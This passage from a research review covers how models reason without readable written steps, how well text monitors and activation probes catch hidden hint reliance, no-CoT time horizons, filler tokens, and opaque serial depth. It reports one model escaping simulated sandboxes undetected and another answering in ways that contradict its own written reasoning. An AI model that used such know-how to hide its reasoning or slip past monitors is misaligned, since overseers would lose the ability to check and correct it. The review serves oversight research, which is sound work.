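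The judging task shows most clearly what an overseer loses. Branch-Solve-Merge wrote about 2,100 tokens per comparison, including its criteria and scores, while the judge distilled from it writes four. The distilled judge agrees with people more often and changes its verdict less often when the order of the two replies is swapped, but it gives no criteria for an overseer to question.

A student that outperforms its teacher must be doing more than repeating the teacher's steps. In the last-letter task, some of the gain came from practice on the format, since training on the model's own direct answers, filtered the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5%.

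The failure in mathematics fits the argument that problems with many dependent steps need written working. But the test was weak, because it had only 7,461 training questions and the teacher's majority answers were right just 57% of the time.

### Learning from a teacher's activations

An earlier method used the reasoning during training. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) first saved a teacher model's activations as it wrote out its steps. They took one set of activations from each layer, pairing lower layers with early steps and higher layers with later ones.

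A student model learned to answer from the question and these activations. A second network, the emulator, learned to predict the activations from the question alone, by minimizing

`Σ_l ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖²`

where z_l is the teacher's activations at layer l and ẑ_l the emulator's prediction. Finally, the researchers connected the emulator to the student and trained the combination on final answers. At this point nothing required the emulator to keep matching the teacher.

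GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 2% of the time after ordinary training on questions and answers. This method raised its accuracy to 96%. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, its accuracy rose from 17% to 22%, compared with 44% when it wrote out its steps.

The final stage of training made the emulator's steps unreadable. For the word problems, the emulator also predicted the teacher's token at each layer, so the researchers could print its steps as text. Before the final stage, the output was "10\*2=20 10+20=30" for a problem with those steps. Afterward, the output was a string of unrelated words beginning with "rewrite", and the strings for different problems started almost identically.

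Accuracy on validation problems rose to 21.9% over the same stage, compared with 13.0% when the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student. Holding the emulator to the teacher's steps therefore lowered accuracy by about nine points in this experiment.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that works better. They train a model to write its steps, then delete tokens from the start of the reasoning and continue training. If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to z_m the reasoning tokens, the training loss after s deletions is

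`loss = −log P_θ(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)`

The number s rises by eight tokens with each pass through the training data until no reasoning is left.

The paper illustrates this with 12 × 34, deleting one token at each stage. The model writes every number with its last digit first, so 48 appears as "8 4" and the answer, 408, as "8 0 4".

| Stage | Text before the answer | What a text monitor can read |
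|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | The tens digit of 48, and 360 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 360, added to something |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 360 |
| 4 | 6 3 | The tens and hundreds digits of 360 |
| 5 | 3 | The hundreds digit of 360 |
| 6 | (none) | Only the question and the answer |

Suppose the model is asked for 12 × 34, miscalculates 12 × 4 as 58, and answers 418. At stage 0, a monitor can point to the mistake. At stage 3, it can see that 360 is right and infer by subtraction that the other number was probably 58. At stage 6, it can only do the multiplication itself and find that the answer is wrong. That is easy here, but on a task the monitor can't do, it would have no way to check the answer.

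The next table compares the two implicit methods with models that never saw any steps and with models that write them.

| Model and task | Never saw steps | Teacher's activations (2023) | Steps removed (2024) | Writes steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4-digit multiplication | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5-digit multiplication | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | – | 99% | 100% |
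| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | – | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | – | 51% | 68% |

The 2023 paper suggested that GPT-2 Small failed at five-digit multiplication because 12 layers were too few. A year later the same model reached 95% accuracy with a different training method, so the method had been the main obstacle. In nine-digit multiplication, removing 246 tokens of written reasoning made the model answer 11 times as fast. Multiplication suits this training because most of the partial products don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them in parallel. Accuracy fell much more on word problems, where one result feeds into the next.

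The method is also unstable. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, but only one solved the task after the last step was removed. Deleting tokens from the end of the reasoning instead of the start worked much worse. The researchers suspect that a model can spread early steps across all the positions of the question, while late steps have to fit into the few positions before the answer. Because deleting from the start works better, the end of the calculation is the part that a monitor can read for longest.

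GPT-2 Small never learned to do 11-digit multiplication without any written steps. However, a version from partway through training, which still wrote some steps, got more than 70% of answers right at four times the speed of full written reasoning. A developer can therefore stop training early so that people can still read some of the model's steps.

### Partial products inside the network

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) examined the internals of a model trained by this method to find out what replaces the deleted steps. The model had two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest network for which the method works on four-digit multiplication. It got every test problem right. The same network trained only on questions and answers got about 1% right, as did a 12-layer network trained that way.

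The researchers describe multiplication column by column. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero. The total for column k, including the carry r from the column before, is

`t_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i·b_j + r_{k−1}`

The last digit of t_k is the answer's digit in column k, and the remaining digits are the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so its digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

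At a given position, each first-layer head in the network attends to just two digits, one from each number, so the position can represent their product. When the network later writes an answer digit, the second-layer heads draw on the positions that hold the products for that column. For the third digit of a four-digit problem, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as products needed for the carry. A probe could also read the column total t_k from the second layer, far more accurately than in the network trained without any steps.

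So the network still does the calculation, though in a different form. The training text listed row totals, such as 48 and 360, whereas the researchers found digit products and column totals in the network's activations. They did not probe for the row totals. An overseer who looked for 48 in the activations might not find it, even if the network multiplies correctly.

The account is also partial. The evidence comes from attention patterns, probes and tests that changed a digit in the question. Bai and colleagues did not patch the stored products to check whether the answer would change.

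Their last experiment may be more useful for oversight. They trained the two-layer network without any written steps but added a penalty when two of its heads failed to encode the column total:

`loss = L_answer + λ · average of (w·h − t_k)²`

Here h is a head's output, w is a learned vector, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The network reached 99% accuracy, and by design a probe could recover the column total from it. A developer can use this method only when they know in advance which intermediate quantity matters.

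The layout of the problem matters too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that a model with 321 parameters is enough for integer multiplication if the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid. On this view, the network's elaborate storage and retrieval compensates for the numbers being written in a line.

### Replacing words with activations

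*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut feeds a language model's final activations back in as its next input, in place of a written token. This is a form of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are activations that the model never writes as text. The model still works through several steps in sequence before it starts its answer, which a model trained by deleting steps can't do.

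Training begins with written steps and replaces each one in turn, starting with the first, with a fixed number of latent steps. For 12 × 34, training a Coconut model would first replace the step that produces 48, while the model still writes the step that produces 360, and then replace that step too. The loss is computed only on the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains the activations to help predict what comes next, not to preserve what the deleted text contained.

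Coconut reached 34.1% accuracy on GSM8K with GPT-2, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for no reasoning. Converting the first latent step into tokens often revealed intermediate values from the calculation.

On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about chains of invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%. The researchers interrupted the latent reasoning and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, its most likely first step was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After another latent step, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch. The researchers interpret this as a breadth-first search that keeps several options open. The accuracy figures are poor evidence for such a search, because a model with the same training schedule but no latent steps scored 95.5%. The latent steps made a clearer difference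 on GSM8K, where the version without them scored 21.6%.

Later methods use more of the written reasoning as a training signal. CODI (2025) trains one model as both teacher and student. The student learns to match, just before the answer, the activations the model has after writing out its reasoning. SIM-CoT (2025) adds a target for every latent step by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the corresponding written step from it. These methods are still used on fairly small models. For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and CODI in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

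### Monitoring the same behavior with and without written steps

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared how well monitors work on written and unwritten reasoning. It tested four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: one that answers directly, one that writes its steps, one trained with CODI and one trained with SIM-CoT. The tasks came from GSM8K and from ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

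The behavior to detect was reliance on a planted hint. The prompt included a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The researchers ran each question with and without the hint, always taking the model's most probable token, so each version had a single answer. They labeled a case as relying on the hint if

`answer with hint ≠ answer without hint, and answer with hint = hint`

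This gives a label for every example, whereas the tests by Guan and colleagues could only estimate the share of answers that a hint had influenced. The hints were correct answers. A model would rarely give a hinted wrong answer without seeing the hint, so with wrong hints a monitor could succeed just by checking whether the model's answer matched the hint.

The original models did not follow the hints consistently. On GSM8K, CODI's accuracy even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further on examples with hints, until each got more than 90% right when given a hint. They saved copies during this training, which gave them models that relied on the hints to different degrees.

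The monitors received only the run with the hint. One was a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which read the written reasoning and had instructions but no training. Others were language models that the researchers trained on labeled examples to read any available text. For the latent models, this text could include a translation of the latent steps, either from SIM-CoT's decoder or from the logit lens, which shows the tokens that the activations would make most probable. The last type was a probe on the activations at the answer.

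The table gives the trained monitors' scores, averaged over the saved copies. A score is the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.50. The monitors learned from examples in GSM8K and ECQA. SVAMP is a different set of mathematics questions, and SIQA is a different set of everyday questions.

| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
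|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
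| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The GSM8K and ECQA figures come from subtracting the reported change from the score on the new dataset, so the last digit may be off by one.

In mathematics, written reasoning helped the text monitor detect reliance on hints because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. One model calculated 16/20 × 100 = 80 and then gave the hinted answer, 60. Mismatches like this appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the other cases. In ECQA the figures were 26% and 7%, since a model can usually find plausible support for any option. When the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from another question, the text monitor's score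 on ECQA rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The logit lens recovered most of this advantage for the latent models in mathematics, where the translated steps often included numbers from the calculation, but it did not help with everyday questions. SIM-CoT's decoder did worse than the logit lens in mathematics, even though it was trained to reconstruct the steps. On ECQA, it turned every latent step into a phrase beginning with "People".

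Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the activations than on whether the reasoning was written. The scores on familiar data support this. But on SIQA, the probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the probe for the model with written steps still scored 0.76.

When a hint is correct, a model usually counts as relying on it if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. Trained monitors that read only an answer can therefore get their high scores by learning which questions are too hard for a small model, without detecting how the model used the hint.

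The probes needed hundreds of labeled examples of the exact behavior, while Qwen3-14B needed none and still scored about 0.88 on GSM8K by reading the written reasoning. An overseer looking for misbehavior that nobody has collected examples of could give a text monitor new instructions, but would have no labels to train a probe. The study covers only one small model and a harmless behavior that the researchers trained in, and none of its models had learned to evade a monitor.

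### What an overseer would need from the teacher

Yu and colleagues' method does not store the teacher's reasoning. An overseer would want to keep that reasoning, along with the answers and the runs that the agreement filter rejected. The filter selects for consistency, so a teacher that always sided with the user's opinion would pass. The stored reasoning might show why the answers agreed.

That record would explain the training data but not the student's later decisions. To check those, the overseer would need to keep the teacher, run it on a sample of the student's new cases and look into disagreements. Either model could be wrong when they disagree, since a student can surpass its teacher, as the distilled judge did. They could also agree for different reasons.

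The teacher's intermediate results could also serve as labels for training a probe or decoder for the student, or for a penalty like the one for column totals. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some latent steps for this kind of supervision. Deng and colleagues (2024) suggest training a model to work both with and without written steps, so that users can choose between speed and a readable record.

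Anyone relying on such a reader would have to retest it after every round of training. In the 2023 experiment by Deng and colleagues, 20 more passes through the data turned readable equations into nonsense while the answers improved.

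## How much models can now work out without writing it down

Deng, Hao and their colleagues taught small models to skip written steps, and each model needed special training. Large general-purpose models now do a good deal of unwritten reasoning without such training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models and reports that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated, according to Taylor and colleagues. Researchers now have a series of measurements of one of these properties, namely how hard a problem a model can solve when it has to answer immediately.

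### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. A model with a three-minute horizon gets about half of its answers right on problems that take a person three minutes, regardless of how long the model runs.

To estimate it, researchers collect questions and establish how long each one takes a person. They use instructions and restrictions on the output format to make the model answer at once, and then they fit a curve to the results:

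`p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·ln t + b))`

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are fitted numbers. The slope a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The curve crosses 50% where a·ln t + b = 0, so the horizon is `t₅₀ = e^(−b/a)`.

A model's reliability on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon depends on the slope, a, of the fitted curve. At 80% success, a·ln t + b equals ln 4, which gives `t₈₀ = t₅₀ · e^(ln 4 / a)`. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a fit for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, with a slope of −0.554 and a 50% horizon of 18.7 minutes. By that fit, the 80% horizon is only about 1.5 minutes, so the model would fail about one in five tasks that take a person that long.

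The human times are often estimates themselves. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and several other groups. They wanted the average time a person would take with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some of their benchmarks came with these times, and they measured others in small trials with people. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of measured times and had it estimate.

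As a check, the researchers used a second measure of difficulty that doesn't involve people. An older reasoning model, o3-mini, attempted each question eight times, and the measure was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in any successful attempt. The researchers also repeated the main analysis using only questions with measured human times, and the trend stayed roughly the same.

### From three minutes to forty

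Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them fairly easy. One problem was to find the number of ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, without writing anything first. It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight). It solved about half of the problems that would take a good student three to four minutes, so its 50% time horizon was about 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 also estimated these times, so they could reflect what is hard for the model rather than what is hard for people.

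Ward and colleagues' study was broader, covering 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026) and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, equivalent to about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. This horizon had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning had been doubling about twice as fast, and the two trends diverged after GPT-4. The researchers attribute the divergence to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the improvement since then.

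They projected a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra appears to have passed seven minutes in 2026. The UK institute estimates that Astra can solve, without written steps, competition problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models it had tested could solve problems of at most about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

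| Estimate | Model | Tasks | Whose time | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition mathematics | Good high-school competitor | About 3.5 minutes |
| Ward and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Many subjects | Average person | About 3 minutes |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* | GPT-6 Astra | Many subjects | Average person | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |
| UK institute | Earlier models | Competition mathematics | Strong competition student | At most about 6 minutes |
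| UK institute | GPT-6 Astra | Competition mathematics | Strong competition student | About 40 minutes |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a strong competition student does more mathematics in 40 minutes than an average person does. Models are also very uneven across subjects, so an overall horizon depends heavily on which tasks go into the average. On the benchmarks that allowed a usable estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging from an AI agent's actions alone whether it was committing sabotage.

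The test behind the broad estimate for Astra was also too easy. It used 37 of the benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve was so flat that it put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour.

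A reader objected that the assumption determines the result. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku, so it is reasonable to add a few very long benchmarks that it couldn't do. The number to add is still a guess, and the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours when between one and twenty imaginary benchmarks of various lengths were added. When the researchers instead dropped the benchmarks that were too easy, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because Astra does best on those tasks.

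The raw scores show the jump more clearly than the horizons do.

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
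| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The researchers gave Astra a different system prompt from the other models, which helped stop it from reasoning in writing, and took one answer per question instead of eight. They don't think this affected the results much. The largest gains came on tasks that need several dependent steps, which earlier models could do only by writing them out.

### Whether Astra had seen the problems

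A model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to work it out, so leaked test problems would inflate its horizon. In September, the institute first estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes and warned that leaked problems might have raised the estimate. The December figure doesn't by itself rule this out, because leaked problems would inflate it in the same way.

Greenblatt checked for memorization by comparing success rates with problem difficulty, since a model that works out its answers should fail more often on harder problems. On several well-known sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without written reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to difficulty, so Greenblatt rejected those sets. On the obscure problems that remained, the success rate fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

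Some evidence suggests that Astra's gain is real. On the competition problems in the broader suite, which seem to be Greenblatt's, Astra's median horizon was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. A leak of mathematics problems also wouldn't explain why Astra improved so much on visual puzzles and causal reasoning. But Greenblatt thought that most of his problems were probably somewhere in the models' training text, though usually without the answer alongside, so contamination remains possible even though the two estimates agree.

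### What a horizon means for an overseer

A no-CoT horizon measures what a model could do without leaving a written record. It does not measure how often models do this, and some write out reasoning they don't need. The measured horizon could also be too low, because reasoning models seldom have to answer instantly and may be bad at it at first.

Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans, but they expected 25 minutes to allow much more. One reader of the Astra estimate argued that a few minutes is plenty of time for a person to form a harmful intention, and that an agent on a long task could think for that long many times. Another replied that competent monitoring should still work,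 since 15 to 60 minutes is too short for an ambitious plan.

A model that can do 20 minutes of work without writing anything down can't simply repeat this to complete longer tasks, because saved activations can't replace written tokens. To build a second 20 minutes of work on the first, it would usually have to write down an intermediate result. Many short, independent judgments are therefore easier to make silently than one long argument.

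### Filler tokens

Models that answer without writing out their reasoning can perform better if experimenters insert meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but the model computes activations at each of them and can use those activations when it answers.

Filler, like a longer prompt, lets a model do more work in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent steps. To solve (12 × 34) + (56 × 78), for example, a network with enough room could compute 408 at one position and 4,368 at another, then add them in later layers to get 4,776. This example is hypothetical, since nobody has established what models calculate during filler.

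Models released before 2024 could not use filler without special training. Greenblatt found that many recent ones can. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, as did adding 300 words of dummy Latin or repeating the problem five times. For models that can use repeats, the gain was roughly constant and made the time horizon about 1.3 times as long. More filler does not always help, and some models do worse with it. On generated arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

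Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on four-digit multiplication. They included ten solved examples in each prompt and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
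| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved much more in arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. But its interface did not let the researchers insert the filler into the model's own reply, so the runs they could count may not be a fair sample. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which also had almost no room to improve.

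The team also had Opus 4.5 check whether the product was odd while it multiplied, and write "N/A" instead of the product if it was. It did so in 33.5% of odd cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate. The check doesn't appear in the text. But it was very easy, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit. On two harder conditions, filler made no significant difference.

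Extra computation may not explain all of these gains. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, and the filler still improved multiplication. The model can't have been working on the question at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. The kind of filler also matters, since lists of animals or colors made a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, abandon the required answer format and score close to zero. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain fillers, but the model gained no advantage from them afterward.

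Astra still benefits from filler on hard tasks. Adding 500 filler tokens raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. But on one test of strategic reasoning, adding ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

A monitor can easily spot a reply padded with numbers. It would be harder to notice if a model could do the same hidden work while writing ordinary sentences, because it could write a long explanation of one thing while working on another. Baherwani and colleagues did not test natural reasoning text as filler. They did train Qwen3-235B with rewards for using the written reasoning on one question to help with another, but it found ways to earn the reward without doing so.

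### Why unwritten reasoning improves

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its controllability, which means how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain. OpenAI treats both as indirect signs of monitorability. Neither directly measures how much a monitor will catch, because a model that can reason silently or control its reasoning text may not do so.

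Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text, before reinforcement learning. Researchers measure its quality by perplexity:

`PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )`

The sum runs over the N tokens of a text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

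A plausible reason is that people leave much of their working out of what they write. A textbook may print "12 × 34 = 408" without the partial products, and a record of a chess game gives the moves without the analysis. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to do the missing work in a single forward pass. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards silent reasoning, even if no developer intends it.

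This makes the loss of written reasoning hard to prevent. A developer can drop a penalty on long reasoning without losing much, but can't easily give up lower perplexity, which accounts for much of a new model's improvement over the last one. Some architecture changes also improve silent reasoning, but developers can more easily avoid those.

By contrast, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which is text written by earlier models and used to train new ones, could increase controllability. Models' control over their reasoning text has grown considerably since March 2026, when OpenAI described it as surprisingly low. OpenAI also found then that control decreased quickly with more training after pretraining, so the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on how a developer uses it.

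### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over the cause

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) separates ordinary conditions from tests in which the developers gave the model a reason to avoid detection. The card reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitors that read both the model's reasoning and its actions also did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

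Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, but Astra scored lower than Sol even when their outputs were about equally long, so brevity can't fully explain the difference.

OpenAI qualifies the result by noting that most of the evidence that Astra could escape its monitors comes from tests that instructed it to try, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* weakens that inference by pointing out that a model on a hard task could write out only the innocent part of its work.

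Researchers agree less about why monitorability fell. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak attributes the fall to a jump in intelligence, and rules out both training pressure on the chain of thought and changes to the architecture. Critics reply that the fall is too large for a jump in intelligence to explain. Some point to Astra's use of looping, which adds depth to a forward pass, though OpenAI says looping played little part. Others suspect the training data, which now includes a lot of writing about how AI companies monitor reasoning.

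The trend in time horizons gives the critics some support. If GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of three minutes in April 2026, a doubling every 373 days would have brought the best models to about four minutes by September. Reaching 15 to 40 minutes at that pace would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years from April. However, the starting figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from under one minute to 62 minutes, and the trend tracks progress over time, not against perplexity. If Astra's pretraining was also far ahead of schedule, its silent reasoning could be what its perplexity would predict. Plotting silent reasoning against perplexity for Astra and earlier OpenAI models would test Korbak's explanation better than comparing dates.

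The November study supports part of each position. It links silent reasoning to better pretraining, as Korbak's account requires. But it also finds that some architectural changes matter, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control. These findings don't show how much each factor contributed to Astra's decline.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of the November study, has warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was also an author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. Under a European Union code of practice, developers report it to the EU's AI Office.

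An overseer who can no longer rely on an agent's written reasoning has to judge it by its actions, unless tools for reading activations improve. The Astra estimate includes a test of how much worse monitoring becomes without that reasoning. Astra acted as the monitor and gave its verdicts without writing any reasoning, at a setting that raised false alarms on 1.5% of honest work. It caught 99% of sabotage when it could read both the agent's reasoning and its actions, but 54% when it could read only the actions. GPT-5.5 caught almost the same shares, 99% and 56%, so Astra's much greater ability to reason silently did not make it better at judging actions alone.

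The UK institute tested action monitoring by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

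## Measuring the computation between readable points

Researchers can measure a no-CoT time horizon only on a finished model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure, opaque serial depth, that researchers can calculate mostly from a model's design. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can run without producing anything a person can read.

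### The longest hidden path

Opaque serial depth is measured on a graph of the whole computation, with a point for each operation and an arrow to every later operation that uses its result. A person can read some of these points, such as the words of the prompt and each token the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another with no readable point in between.

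Counting layers gives a rough measure of the computation between readable points. In a 60-layer transformer that writes text, the path from one token to the next passes through 60 layers. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 60-layer model ran all its layers four times, the path would be 240 layers long. If it instead ran them once for each of 100 latent steps in place of text, as Coconut does on a smaller scale, the hidden path would be 6,000 layers long.

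| 60-layer model | Longest chain over 100 steps | Readable points | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a token at every step | 6,000 layers | One every 60 layers | 60 layers |
| Loops four times before each token | 24,000 layers | One every 240 layers | 240 layers |
| Takes 100 latent steps | 6,000 layers | None until the end | 6,000 layers |

The model that writes text and the model that takes latent steps can build equally long arguments, but an overseer can read the first model's progress 100 times along the way.

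Filler tokens don't change these counts. A written token can carry a result back to the first layer because the model's output determines the token, but a filler token is fixed in advance, such as the "8" that follows "7" whatever the model has just computed. Activations saved at earlier positions feed only into higher layers, so a path across 300 filler positions still passes through at most 60 layers.

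### Counting operations

Layers are too vague for an exact measure, since designers can disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a definition from complexity theory, where a circuit is a network of simple operations that each take one or two numbers. The depth of a function f is

`depth(f) = min_C ( longest path in C )`

where C ranges over circuits that compute f. A limit on the size of C rules out a giant table of ready-made answers. The opaque serial depth is then the largest such depth for any readable point, computed from the readable points before it.

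Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply a simple function. The second takes four steps. Each unit multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel (one step), adds the products in two pairs and then adds the two totals (two steps), and applies the function (one step). The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

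The same accounting gives these figures for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

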